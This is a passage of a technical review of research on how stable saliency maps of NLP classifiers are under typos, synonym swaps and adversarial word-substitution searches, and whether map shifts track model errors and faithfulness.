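Ivankay and colleagues made a much broader comparison in their first study, using five datasets: AG News, two sets of film reviews, Yelp reviews and a collection of reliable and unreliable news articles. They trained three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) and three older kinds of classifier (a convolutional network and two recurrent ones) on each dataset. They tested plain gradients, IG and, where a model had them, attention weights.

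The search blanks out each word in turn to see how much the map changes, then works through the words in order of that change. For each word, it tries up to 15 near-synonyms of the same part of speech, and it may change up to 40% of the text. The control picks both the word and the synonym at random.

The search lowered the correlation more than the control did for all models, datasets and methods. For plain gradients and IG, no architecture was clearly steadier, so the instability isn't unique to transformers. Attention weights seemed steadier in the transformers than in the recurrent network, though within BERT they changed more in the later layers. Ivankay and colleagues show the average correlations only as curves, so the direction of these differences is clearer than their size.

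They also randomized one half of the search at a time, and the choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of which word to replace. The search did only slightly worse than the full version when it picked words at random but used the best synonym for each, and only slightly better than the fully random control when it picked the best words but used random synonyms.

This seems to conflict with the idea that a typo does the most damage in the highest-scoring word, but the difference is probably due to how much text is edited. A search allowed to change 40% of the words in a short review will reach most of the content words in any order, and Ivankay and colleagues found that the order mattered less as they changed more words. The choice of word should matter much more when an edit changes only one word in twenty.

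### Replacements that fit the sentence

Synonyms from a list ignore the rest of the sentence. In their follow-up, Ivankay and colleagues instead mask a word and let DistilBERT propose words that fit the gap. They tested the same datasets, classifiers and kinds of map as before. To save time, they mask up to 15% of a text at once. They measure the result with $k$, the change in the map divided by the change in the text, so a higher value means a less stable map. In the Intel example described earlier, the fluent version came from the new search and the garbled one from the old. Two more examples compare the searches:

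| Original text | New search: correlation | New search: k | Old search: correlation | Old search: k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports story about the Patriots | 0.02 | 14.9 | 0.22 | 3.4 |
| "press the delete key" | −0.05 | 30 | 0.60 | 1.1 |

They again plot averages over whole datasets and summarize each curve by the area under it. This area was usually 30% to 50% larger for the new search when the change in the text was measured with a sentence encoder, and 50% to 150% larger when it was measured with perplexity. The larger gain is partly due to DistilBERT, which learned to propose predictable words. Such words keep perplexity low, so the new search has an advantage on that measure regardless of how much the map changes.

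The true maximum of $k$ may be higher than these figures. The published algorithm keeps the replacement that changes the map most, regardless of how much it changes the text. The search would therefore discard a closer paraphrase with a slightly smaller effect on the map, even though that paraphrase could have a larger $k$.

### Do the altered sentences keep their meaning?

The four papers describe their edits as meaning-preserving or imperceptible, but none includes a human evaluation to check this. They rely on sentence encoders, perplexity and grammar checkers, and only some of their printed examples fit that description.

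| Source | Original | Altered | Map correlation | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivankay and colleagues, follow-up | "press the delete key" | "hit the delete key" | −0.05 | yes |
| Atmakuri and colleagues | "a gorgeous, high-spirited musical" | "a resplendent, high-spirited musical" | not given | yes |
| Ivankay and colleagues, first study | "romanians pitch rumsfeld" | "romanians pitch clinton" | −0.07 | no, another politician |
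| Sinha and colleagues | "a charming and often affecting journey" | "a beautifull and often afflicted rook" | not given | no |
| Sinha and colleagues | "slow very , very slow" | "slow crucially , highly lent" | not given | barely |

"Hit the delete key" is the most convincing case, since no reader would say the meaning had changed, and the classifier's confidence only fell from 0.99 to 0.95. But the sentence has just four words, so a change in one score can sharply lower the correlation. If the words originally scored 0.6, 0, 0.3 and 0.1, lowering only the first score to 0 would bring the Pearson correlation between the old and new scores to 0.

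The word "lent" in the last row is French for "slow". Other French replacements in the study by Sinha and colleagues or the first study by Ivankay and colleagues include "mignon" for "charming", "nouvelle" for "new" and "conte" for "story". Both studies take their synonyms from the same published set of word embeddings, which evidently contains some French. Atmakuri and colleagues use that set too. The three studies therefore share this weakness and don't independently confirm that small changes of wording are enough.

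Another result from the first Ivankay study suggests the same thing. The team listed the replacements their search picked most often for each dataset, such as "cinematographic" for "movie", and applied them to new texts without consulting the model. This lowered the correlation more than random synonyms did. Edits found for one model also affected the maps of other models. In some cases, when these edits changed about 10% of the words, they lowered the average correlation by about 0.4 more than the control did. The models may share weak points, or the replacements may disturb any model trained on ordinary text because they are odd English, as "a cinematographic" is in place of "a movie". Repeating the test after readers have removed the odd replacements would distinguish between these explanations.

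Drawing substitute words from a language model avoids the French replacements, but a word can fit the gap and still mean something different from the original, as when "peek at the week" becomes "peek at the playoffs" in the follow-up. Atmakuri and colleagues had tried this approach with BERT and abandoned it because many of the proposed words were unrelated to the original.

Automatic checks don't settle whether the noise changed a sentence's meaning either. Atmakuri and colleagues' sentence encoder flagged a change of meaning in 8.5% of sentences with misspellings but only 5.6% of those with synonyms. Most readers would expect the opposite, since a misspelt word is still the same word. The higher rate may well reflect how the encoder's own tokenizer splits misspelt words.

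The edits also make sentences less fluent. On SST-2, the original sentences in the study by Sinha and colleagues had an average perplexity of 131, while the sentences their L2 search selected averaged between 238 and 287, depending on the classifier. The selected sentences had lower perplexity than the average candidate the search considered, but it's hard to call such edits imperceptible.

Some edits preserve the meaning of the input but change the saliency map a great deal. It is unknown how common these edits are, and the published success rates are probably too high for edits that a reader would accept as paraphrases.

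### What counts as the same prediction

All of these searches require the predicted class to stay the same, but a two-class classifier can meet that condition even if its confidence falls almost to 0.5. In one example from Sinha and colleagues, changing "a sometimes tedious film" to "a occasionally exasperating flick" lowers DistilBERT's confidence that the review is negative from 0.98 to 0.57 without changing the label.

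This can't explain the whole shift. DistilBERT's average confidence on SST-2 fell from 0.97 to 0.82 as the search replaced up to four words, while RoBERTa's stayed at 0.98. Yet RoBERTa's maps were about as unstable as DistilBERT's when few words changed. A stricter search could require confidence to stay within, say, 0.02 of the original, and RoBERTa's figures suggest such a search would still find large shifts.

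### Why typos look mild under random noise and severe here

Marjanović and colleagues found that keyboard slips were among the mildest kinds of noise, whereas misspellings had the highest success rate in the study by Atmakuri and colleagues. These findings are compatible, because "mild" in the random-noise study means milder than leetspeak or UNK, and such noise can still change the saliency map a lot.

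The biggest difference is probably which word receives the typo. A random typo usually misses the highest-scoring word, but Atmakuri and colleagues always misspell that word first. If that doesn't move the map enough, they go on to further words, whereas Marjanović and colleagues, at a noise level of 5%, change at most one word in a text of fewer than 40.

Selecting the worst case can also make a rare effect look common. For example, if one replacement in ten lowers the similarity of the maps to 0.4 and the other nine leave it at 0.85, selecting the worst of the ten gives 0.4.

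| What a study reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Average similarity after a random replacement | about 0.8 |
| Share of random replacements below a cut-off of 0.6 | 10% |
| Average similarity after the worst of 15 replacements | 0.49 |
| Success rate of a search over 15 replacements | 79% |

The last figure is $1 - 0.9^{15}$. With 50 replacements per word, the number Sinha and colleagues allow, it would exceed 99%. The model and the maps are the same in every row. Real candidates for a word resemble one another, so their effects aren't independent and the gain from searching is smaller than these figures imply. The modest gaps in Sinha and colleagues' results also suggest this. Searching probably matters less for misspellings than for synonyms, because the search seems to try few spellings of each word.

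The success rates in the table also depend on a threshold, so similarities of 0.59 and 0.1 count the same. A search can also succeed without changing the most important word. Burger and colleagues, whose searches target LIME, give an example where "headaches" has a weight of 2.80 and no other word exceeds 0.30. After the edits that met their strictest threshold, "headaches" had a weight of 3.06 and no other word exceeded 0.27. The search counted as a success because the minor words had changed, but a reader would still have named headaches as the reason for the prediction.

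An experiment that takes fairly little compute would show how much each of these differences contributes. Someone could misspell one random word in each of the 872 sentences, then separately misspell the highest-scoring word, and report the average similarity and the share of sentences below 0.6 for each condition. Adding the full search as a third condition would show how much the selection contributes.

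### Searches from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent work uses a different kind of explanation or addresses a different question, so it doesn't replicate these searches on gradient maps. Burger and colleagues' 2025 study of LIME supports the general point that a search can push an explanation below a chosen threshold, though in its examples the wording gets worse as the edits accumulate. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) uses gradients to detect edited texts, but it keeps only edits that change the prediction.

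*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the worst-case approach to several families of open-weight language models. It compares the 20 most active internal features before and after an edit, rather than saliency maps. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers have given a human-readable label. The edits come in three strengths: a synonym for one content word, synonyms for all the content words before the target, and a complete rewording by a small Gemma model. As in the studies of saliency maps, the true worst-case overlap may be lower than the overlap an attack finds. The two weaker edits take their synonyms from WordNet, so some of them probably change the sentence's meaning.

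## Do shifts in the map track the model's output and stability?

If saliency maps shifted mainly when the model itself became unreliable, a developer could use the shifts to find doubtful predictions without knowing the right answers. That hope combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Kinds of noise that move the maps more also lower the model's accuracy more.
- For a single text, a larger shift in the map goes with a larger change in the output.
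- Map shifts reveal instability that the model's confidence doesn't.

Marjanović and colleagues support the claim about kinds of noise reasonably well. They argue for the claim about confidence but don't test it on individual texts.

### What completeness guarantees

Integrated Gradients (IG) has an exact arithmetic link to the output. By completeness, the scores for a text $x$ sum to $f(x) - f(b)$, where $b$ is the baseline. Writing the same equation for an altered text $x'$ with baseline $b'$ and subtracting gives

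$$\sum_i \big(\text{IG}_i(x') - \text{IG}_i(x)\big) = \big[f(x') - f(x)\big] - \big[f(b') - f(b)\big]$$

If the edit doesn't change the baseline's output, the last bracket is zero, and the change in the map's total equals the change in the output. The absolute changes in the scores must add up to at least as much:

$$\sum_i \big|\text{IG}_i(x') - \text{IG}_i(x)\big| \;\ge\; \big|f(x') - f(x)\big|$$

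For example, if a typo lowers the logit from 3 to 1, the scores must change by at least 2 in total. If the scores change by only 0.1 in total, the logit can't have changed by more than 0.1. In a text of $n$ words, at least one score must change by at least $1/n$ of the change in the logit.

The guarantee holds only if both maps explain the same class, the baseline's output stays the same, and each word's score is the sum of its token scores. Swapping one token for another doesn't affect a baseline of zeros or padding tokens, but a typo that splits a word makes the baseline longer, which may change the model's output on it. In the earlier "astoumding" example, taking the mean of the three token scores lowers the map's total by 0.40 although the model's output hasn't changed.

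The scores can change even when the output doesn't, because they can move between words without changing their total. In the two-word model from before, the logit is $z = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, and the IG scores with a baseline of zero are $x_1(1-x_2)$ and $x_2(1-x_1)$. If $x_1$ is 0.5 and an edit moves $x_2$ from 0.2 to 0.8, the scores change from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.4). The total absolute shift is 0.6, but the logit is 0.5 both times.

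Marjanović and colleagues measure map stability with Pearson correlation, which doesn't measure changes in the sum of the scores, even though completeness ties that sum to the output. Suppose five words score 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.00. Halving every score halves the output's lead over the baseline, and adding 0.10 to every score raises the output by 0.50, yet the correlation with the old map is exactly 1 in both cases. In the two-word example, the correlation is −1 although the output hasn't changed. Whether this kind of map stability is related to the output therefore has to be tested empirically.

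### Do the noise types that move maps also lower accuracy?

In experiments by Marjanović and colleagues, accuracy typically fell steeply as the noise level rose. On SST-2, leetspeak, MASK and UNK did the most damage, while synonyms and keyboard slips usually did the least. The same kinds of noise shifted the maps in roughly the same order. In a pattern peculiar to ELECTRA, MASK hurt the model's accuracy most on SemEval and also made its maps least stable at low noise levels.

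How closely shifts in the map track the model's output depends on the saliency method. SmoothGrad's maps on GPT-2 and OPT stayed highly stable with half the words altered, even though accuracy had fallen far. Marjanović and colleagues prefer Integrated Gradients (IG) for smaller models partly because shifts in its maps reflect accuracy better. That is a sensible reason to choose a method, but anyone who chooses IG for this reason needs to test it on new models or new kinds of noise to confirm the match.

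The seven kinds of noise also form only about four distinct groups, because the three character-level edits had similar effects, as did MASK and UNK. Two unrelated rankings of four groups agree completely one time in 24. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, since similar patterns appeared across models and datasets, but the size of the edit could explain them. Leetspeak rewrites most of a word, which could both lower accuracy and shift the map even if neither effect depended on the other.

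Some of the loss in accuracy also comes from lost information rather than instability. Except at very high noise levels, altering the words that annotators had marked lowered accuracy more than altering random words or those ranked highest by gradients. Once every noun, verb, adjective and adverb had changed, further edits made little difference until almost none of the text remained. Without "astounding" in its input, a model may have no good way to recover the answer, and its map should change.

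The ranking of noise types isn't a fixed fact about language models either. Moradi and Samwald measured accuracy on film reviews using the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa:

| Edit | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 94.0% |
| Changed verb tense | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| Repeated word | 87.6% | 90.1% |
| Inserted character | 77.1% | 79.3% |
| Neighbouring key | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| Deleted word | 73.7% | 74.5% |
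| Synonyms | 67.5% | 74.2% |
| Common misspellings | 62.0% | 64.0% |

Here synonym replacement is among the most harmful edits, lowering performance more than neighbouring-key typos in 19 of the 20 combinations of four models and five tasks. This may be because it changes more words per text. Moradi and Samwald describe the typo as a change to one randomly selected word, while their synonym procedure replaces "words contained in the sample", which could be many.

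The effect of typos is also surprisingly large. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 19 points in Moradi and Samwald's test, so if the altered texts are a fair sample of the test set, at least 19% of the predicted labels must have changed. Atmakuri and colleagues changed only about 4% of labels by misspelling the highest-scoring words. Moradi and Samwald's typos were therefore probably denser than their description suggests.

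Even if average map shift and average output change were perfectly correlated across kinds of noise, that would be weak evidence about how they relate in individual texts. Suppose three texts under mild noise have map shifts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and output changes of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Under severe noise, the shifts are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the output changes are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Both averages rise from 0.2 under mild noise to 0.6 under severe noise, but under either kind of noise, the text with the largest map shift has the smallest output change.

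Marjanović and colleagues report map stability only as averages and don't report whether a text's map shift correlates with the change in its output. Relative output stability, a measure by Agarwal and colleagues, uses both quantities for each input, but it is the largest ratio between them, which doesn't show whether they rise together.

### Confidence that stays too high

A warning sign would be most useful when the model is wrong but confident. Marjanović and colleagues measure predictive uncertainty as the entropy of the output probabilities, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. The entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split between two classes. For epistemic uncertainty, they use the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model repeatedly with random units switched off.

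Both kinds of uncertainty usually rose with noise, but often more slowly than accuracy fell. Leetspeak cut BERT's accuracy on SST-2 steeply, with little or no rise in either kind of uncertainty. RoBERTa's uncertainty rose only slightly, even where the model lost as much accuracy as the others. On HateXplain, leetspeak, MASK and UNK lowered the uncertainty of every model except GPT-2. One possible reason is that the annotated test posts are hateful or offensive, while the training data also seem to include a neutral class. If an edit hides the abusive words, a model may classify the post as neutral with high confidence.

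The paper's account of MASK is not quite consistent. The main text says MASK has the greatest effect on both kinds of uncertainty, while the appendix lists it among the edits that lower accuracy on SST-2 without a matching change in the uncertainty curves. Both statements can be true if MASK raised uncertainty more than other noise did, but too little to match the drop in accuracy.

The two uncertainty measures behaved similarly, and Marjanović and colleagues infer from this that the overconfidence comes from training. But they may have done so because they overlap. If every dropout run gives a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and its entropy is 0.69. If half the runs give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the average and its entropy are the same, even though the two halves give opposite predictions. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual runs separates the cases, leaving 0 in the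 first and about 0.64 in the second. If the study used the entropy of the average without this subtraction, its epistemic measure also includes ordinary ambiguity.

They offer two reasons why map shifts could warn of errors that confidence misses. First, some types of noise affect the maps and the model's uncertainty differently. Leetspeak, for example, shifts BERT's maps on SST-2 but barely raises its uncertainty. Second, adding noise to a text tests how close it lies to the decision boundary, the dividing line between two predicted classes.

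The boundary argument is incomplete because a gradient map depends on the model's slope rather than on the distance to the boundary. In a linear classifier, the plain-gradient map never changes, even for a text so close to the boundary that the smallest edit changes its label. If the model is strongly curved in a region far from the boundary, the map can change a lot there with little risk that the label will change.

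Map stability is also hard to use as a warning in practice, because a deployed model receives texts that may already contain typos, with no clean copy for comparison. Someone would have to add more noise and measure how far the map moves. Running the model once on each altered copy would also show whether the output changes, while an IG map with 50 steps takes 50 gradient computations per copy. Map shifts are therefore worth computing for this purpose only if they provide information that the output changes don't.

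### Are maps less plausible when the model is uncertain?

Marjanović and colleagues measure only one relation text by text, the one between uncertainty and plausibility. To score plausibility, they rank a text's words by saliency and go down the list. At each word that the annotators marked, they calculate the share of words so far that were marked, and then they average these shares. If the marked words rank first and third, the score is $(1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83$. They then compute the Spearman correlation between this score and uncertainty, using only texts that the model classified correctly.

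The table gives the range of these correlations across five models, four saliency methods and both kinds of uncertainty. The last column comes from a separate analysis that also includes wrong predictions.

| Dataset | Clean text | Including altered text | 90–95% noise, all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −0.37 to 0.12 | −0.38 to 0.00 | −0.32 to 0.09 |
| SemEval | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.11 |
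| HateXplain | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 0.45 | −0.09 to 0.14 |

High model uncertainty does not reliably indicate that a map will look wrong to a person. On the two social media datasets, the maps agree better with the annotators when the model is less certain. With altered texts included, SST-2 shows the expected negative correlation between uncertainty and plausibility, but it is weak.

The 40 SST-2 correlations for clean text come from at most 62 sentences. With so few sentences, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.26 in either direction, and only two of the 40 are larger. Adding altered copies of the same sentences makes the sample look bigger than it is, because the copies aren't independent.

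Differences between saliency methods in these results are unsafe to interpret. Both published versions of the table label the columns Guided Backpropagation, Input×Gradient, IG and SmoothGrad, in that order. OPT has the repeated values noted earlier, and in the other models, the methods with nearly matching values change with the dataset. For ELECTRA on SST-2 with noise, the correlations with epistemic uncertainty are −0.383, −0.380, −0.164 and −0.175, so Guided Backpropagation nearly matches Input×Gradient. On HateXplain, the correlations with predictive uncertainty are 0.444, 0.240, 0.452 and 0.247, so Guided Backpropagation nearly matches IG.

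Nothing about the methods explains why the pairings between them should change. Mixed-up columns are a likelier cause, and they would undermine the paper's remark that SmoothGrad has the weakest correlations. The correlations on SemEval and HateXplain are positive regardless of column order, because every value is positive, both for clean text and when altered text is included.

### Does noisy training data explain the positive sign?

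Marjanović and colleagues suggest that this is because models trained on noisy text become better at finding the important words when uncertain. Tweets and social media posts contain slang and misspellings, but the film reviews contain few.

The added noise didn't create the positive correlations, since they exist without it, and on SemEval all of them are weaker once altered texts are included. Noise in the training data still might have created them. On HateXplain, the researchers considered whether leetspeak spellings of offensive words had made leetspeak a sign of one class. The team concluded that it wasn't, because words mixing letters and digits make up between 0.7% and 1.0% of the words in every class, and the maps don't give leetspeak words more weight.

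No model in the study was fine-tuned on the same texts with and without noise. The three datasets also differ in subject, length, difficulty and annotators, any of which could change the sign. Fine-tuning one model on clean SST-2 and another on SST-2 with added typos would test the explanation directly.

Leaving out wrong predictions could by itself produce a positive correlation between uncertainty and plausibility. For example, a set of 400 texts could contain 200 certain and 200 uncertain ones, with plausible maps for half of each group, so the two are unrelated across the full set. Suppose the model gets every certain text right. It also gets 90 of the 100 uncertain texts with plausible maps right, but only 50 of the 100 with implausible maps, perhaps because it relied on the wrong words. Among correct predictions, 64% of the uncertain texts then have plausible maps, compared with 50%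 of the certain ones.

This effect should be largest where the model makes the most mistakes. The classifiers get about a third of HateXplain wrong, and HateXplain has the strongest positive correlations. Those correlations disappear in the analysis that includes wrong predictions, but that analysis also uses extreme noise, so including wrong predictions may not be the cause. SemEval fits the pattern less well because its classifiers are wrong on only 6% to 9% of clean texts.

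The plausibility measure may also contribute, because it rises with the share of words that annotators marked. A map of random scores gets 0.22 on average if they marked 2 of 20 words, and 0.57 if they marked 10. If the model is less certain about texts with a larger share of marked words, perhaps because those texts are short, plausibility will rise with uncertainty even if the maps are random.

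The SemEval correlations between map plausibility and predictive uncertainty seem to reflect a property of the texts, which would affect all four saliency methods alike. For BERT on clean text, the correlations are 0.237, 0.248, 0.238 and 0.249, which are close for methods that produce different maps. Subtracting the average plausibility of randomly shuffled maps from each text's score would remove this effect, and repeating the analysis on all clean predictions would remove any effect of using only some of them.

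### Can word importance reveal an altered text?

Research on detecting attacks offers some indirect evidence. Tuck and Verma built a detector that ranks a text's words by the size of their gradients and masks each of the top 20 in turn. It measures how far each mask shifts the sentence embedding, which is the average of the last layer's vectors. A small recurrent network then uses the gradient sizes and these shifts to classify the text as original or altered. Tuck and Verma tested the detector with RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a related encoder, on film reviews, Yelp reviews and news. Two of the three attacks they used replace words, and the third misspells them.

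Masking a word moved the embeddings of altered texts about twice as far as those of original texts (0.028 compared with 0.014). But masking random words gave nearly the same ratio (0.026 to 0.013). The altered text as a whole is therefore more sensitive, and observing this doesn't require a saliency map.

Ranking words by gradient instead of choosing them at random raised detection accuracy from 78% to 89%, averaged over the 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack. Some of this gain may come from the gradient sizes, which the random version doesn't receive.

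Detection also didn't always depend on locating the edits. For the two attacks that replace words, ranking methods that put the altered words nearer the top tended to detect more attacks, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.66. For misspellings, the correlation was −0.10, but with gradient ranking they were the easiest attack to detect for every dataset and model, at 90% to 97% accuracy.

On Yelp reviews, Tuck and Verma found that gradient ranking placed over 80% of the altered words in the top 20 when an attack had changed six words or fewer. Marjanović and colleagues found no such preference for altered words. The attacks probably explain the difference, since they target words that matter to the prediction, and Tuck and Verma kept only edits that changed the prediction.

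Because of that selection, the study can't distinguish an edited text from an unedited text near the decision boundary. It also doesn't compare a text's map with the map of its altered version. Its results support the narrower conclusion that the gradients of a single text help detect edits that changed the prediction. Tuck and Verma cite Alhazmi and colleagues (2025) as an earlier example of detection from attribution scores.

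### Measures of stability that use no saliency map

To find out whether map shifts reveal instability, one needs a measure of instability that doesn't itself come from the map. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, propose a score for each text in a dataset. They turn every text into one vector at the model's first layer and another at its last, and link each text to its nearest neighbours in both. They then compare the distances between neighbouring texts $p$ and $q$ at the two layers:

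$$\gamma(p,q) = \frac{d_{\text{last}}(p,q)}{d_{\text{first}}(p,q)}, \qquad \text{score}(p) = \text{average over neighbours } q \text{ of } \big(\gamma^3 + \gamma^{-3}\big)$$

The distance is effective resistance, which treats the links as electrical resistors and counts two texts as close if many short paths connect them. The score is lowest, at 2, when the model preserves every distance. It rises to about 8.1 if the model doubles or halves the distances, so a text counts as fragile if the model moves it away from its neighbours or closer to them.

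Cheng and colleagues checked the score by comparing the 1% of texts with the lowest scores to the 1% with the highest. They applied the same amount of deletion, insertion and swapping to both groups and compared the output embeddings before and after. For BERT on SST-2, the cosine similarity was 0.991 for the supposedly stable texts and 0.871 for the fragile ones. The gap was much smaller for RoBERTa (0.999 versus 0.990).

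They also compared their score with one based on the Jacobian, the matrix of the output's derivatives, using GPT-2 and edits generated with the spaCy library. Ranking texts by the Jacobian score is similar to ranking them by gradient size. On SST-2, the Jacobian ranking didn't separate the groups, with similarities of 0.9964 and 0.9965, while their own score gave 0.998 and 0.977. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the Jacobian ranking did separate them, with similarities of 0.994 and 0.979. So a text with large gradients isn't necessarily fragile, though this comparison concerns the size of gradients, not how much they shift.

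The score is useful here because it doesn't use word-level attributions. However, the check covers only the two extremes, so it doesn't test how well the score orders the other 98% of texts. The score also measures instability relative to the rest of the dataset, so adding texts could change a text's score.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, instead look at the model's final step. They ask how far the last hidden vector $h$ can move before the vector of output probabilities changes by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. To first order, the answer is at least

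$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert J\rVert_F}, \qquad \lVert J\rVert_F^2 = \sum_i o_i^2\,\lVert w_i - \mu\rVert^2$$

where $o_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $w_i$ is its vector of output weights and $\mu$ is the average of these vectors weighted by probability. They designed this bound for models that predict the next token.

A high bound doesn't always mean that the top prediction is stable. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with how evenly the model spread its probability over the vocabulary. If a thousand tokens each have a probability of about 0.001, a small perturbation can change which one ranks first while barely changing any probability. The bound rose with the top token's lead over the runner-up only in a second set of 360 prompts, where the model was confident, with a correlation of 0.62.

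For a classifier with two classes, the bound adds nothing to confidence. If the probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$, the formula reduces to

$$\lVert J\rVert_F = \sqrt{2}\;p(1-p)\,\lVert w_1 - w_2\rVert$$

The weight vectors are the same for every text, so $\delta$ ranks texts exactly as confidence does. For the sentiment classifiers in most of the noise studies, it therefore can't be used to check whether map shifts add information beyond confidence. The *SALMAN* score can be used for this because it depends on how the whole network rearranges texts.

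### A test on single texts

The missing experiment needs no human annotations, so it could use all 872 SST-2 validation sentences instead of 62. For each sentence, a researcher would make, say, 20 copies with one random typo each, then do the same with synonyms and with MASK. For every copy, they would record how much the difference between the two logits changes and how much the map explaining that difference shifts. Logits are better than probabilities here because a probability change from 0.99 to 0.999 looks negligible, although the logit difference rises from 4.6 to 6.9.

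The central result would be the correlation between a sentence's average map shift and its average output change under one kind of noise. With 872 sentences, the standard error is about 0.03, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be distinguishable from zero. Within each sentence, one could also check whether the copies with the largest map shifts have the largest output changes. To test whether edit size explains the relation, one could compare copies whose typos add the same number of tokens and move the embeddings about equally far.

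For IG, the test must allow for the part of the relation that completeness guarantees. Let $U$ be the sum of all increases in word scores and $D$ the sum of all decreases. With a fixed baseline output, the output changes by $U - D$, while the total absolute shift is $U + D$. The difference between the shift and the size of the output change is

$$(U + D) - |U - D| = 2\min(U, D)$$

which measures how much credit has moved between words without affecting the output. If the scores change from (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05, 0.00) to (0.30, 0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05), both $U$ and $D$ are 0.30 and the whole shift of 0.60 is redistribution. An interesting finding would be that this redistribution is larger in texts whose output also changes a lot, because completeness doesn't require it.

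Testing whether map shifts reveal hidden errors requires labels and enough confident mistakes. A RoBERTa classifier with 94% accuracy makes only about 50 mistakes on SST-2, whereas the HateXplain classifiers make around 350 on their 1,142 test posts. Among predictions with confidence above a threshold such as 0.95, a researcher would check whether noise shifts the maps more for wrong predictions than for correct ones. They would then predict errors from confidence and the output changes under noise, and test whether adding map shifts improves error prediction on new texts. If it doesn't, a developer can look for unreliable predictions using the outputs alone.

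## Is a steadier map a better explanation?

Many studies of map stability treat a large shift under input noise as a fault in the explanation. The opposing view is that the map changed because the noise changed the model's computation. Which view is right determines whether a method that produces steadier maps has improved them or only made them less responsive to the model.

### Why instability looks like a defect

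*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) collects the assumptions researchers rely on to test whether an explanation is faithful. One of them, the prediction assumption, holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs that produce similar outputs. Ivankay and colleagues use this assumption to justify their search for synonyms that damage explanations, and argue that fragile explanations undermine trust in settings such as healthcare.

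The healthcare case also supports an argument that doesn't need the assumption. Suppose a classifier flags urgent patient notes, and a doctor reads the map of one note to learn what the model responds to. The map highlights "chest pain", so she expects the model to respond to chest pain in other notes too. If correcting a typo elsewhere in the note moves the highest score to the name of the ward, her expectation fails even for a nearly identical note. Each map may be right for its own input, but neither shows her what the model responds to across notes.

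Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious about the assumption than some who cite them. They state it without defending it and leave the debate about its merits to later work. They also point out that every explanation simplifies the model, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find a counterexample. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. By that standard, map correlations near zero on a handful of edited sentences are weak evidence about whether a method is good enough for other inputs.

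### Why a faithful map may have to move

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. Even a two-class model that reasoned at random would keep its label half the time. Small edits can change a model's answer, so presumably they also sometimes change how it reaches the same answer. In those cases, a faithful map has to change even though the label doesn't.

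Ju and colleagues tested this without saliency maps. They trained a classifier in which an extractor selects about 20% of the words in an SST-2 sentence and a second network sees only those words. They then searched for synonym replacements that changed the selection as much as possible while keeping the label the same. When comparing selections, they counted a synonym as the same word as the original.

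| Words replaced | Average overlap of the two selections | Sentences with no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 31.8% |
| 20% | 0.18 | 50.5% |

Two random selections of four words from a 20-word sentence have an average overlap of 0.20. With 20% of the words replaced, the selections were therefore about as different as random ones, although the label hadn't changed.

This shows that a model can reach the same label from different words, but not how often ordinary classifiers do so. The extractor either keeps a word or drops it, so a slight change in how it weights words can replace one with another. The experiment also had no control with random synonyms. And because the extractor processes the whole sentence, it could determine the class itself and select words that match. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be tested like any other.

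In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) define similar outputs more strictly. Their search allows a synonym only if the model's output score stays within a small tolerance, which rules out edits that keep the label but sharply lower the model's confidence. They still treat stability as a sign of faithfulness, but they concede that low stability could come from the model or from the method. Even an identical output wouldn't show which is responsible, since the IG scores in the earlier two-word example changed although the logit didn't.

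The objection matters most to a developer looking for faults. If a model relies on "astounding" in a review but switches to "music" after a typo, the developer needs a map that shows the switch. A method that smooths it away hides a weakness in the model. The doctor's complaint is still valid in that case, because she can't use the explanation whether the fault is in the model or the map. But fixing the problem would require improving the model rather than making the map steadier.

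### A map that never moves

Suppose a method gave the first word of every text a score of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Replacing words with typos or synonyms would never change its maps, so the correlation would always be 1 and no search could lower it. But the maps would be useless, because they wouldn't depend on the model or on what the text means.

The prediction assumption does rule out such a method, because Jacovi and Goldberg add that dissimilar decisions should have dissimilar explanations. Stability scores test only whether similar cases get similar maps.

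SmoothGrad on GPT-2 and OPT is close to this extreme. Its maps stayed almost the same when half the words changed, and they agreed poorly with human annotators even on clean text. Marjanović and colleagues attribute SmoothGrad's stability to its averaging, and say that it "does not show specific patterns in model instability".

A map can disagree with annotators and still be faithful to the model. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions. The model still gave its original answer in 64% of cases. A faithful map of such a model might give the question little weight, although any annotator would mark it as essential. Maps that hardly change when half the text changes are harder to defend as faithful, especially since the models' accuracy dropped sharply.

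### Stability and faithfulness side by side

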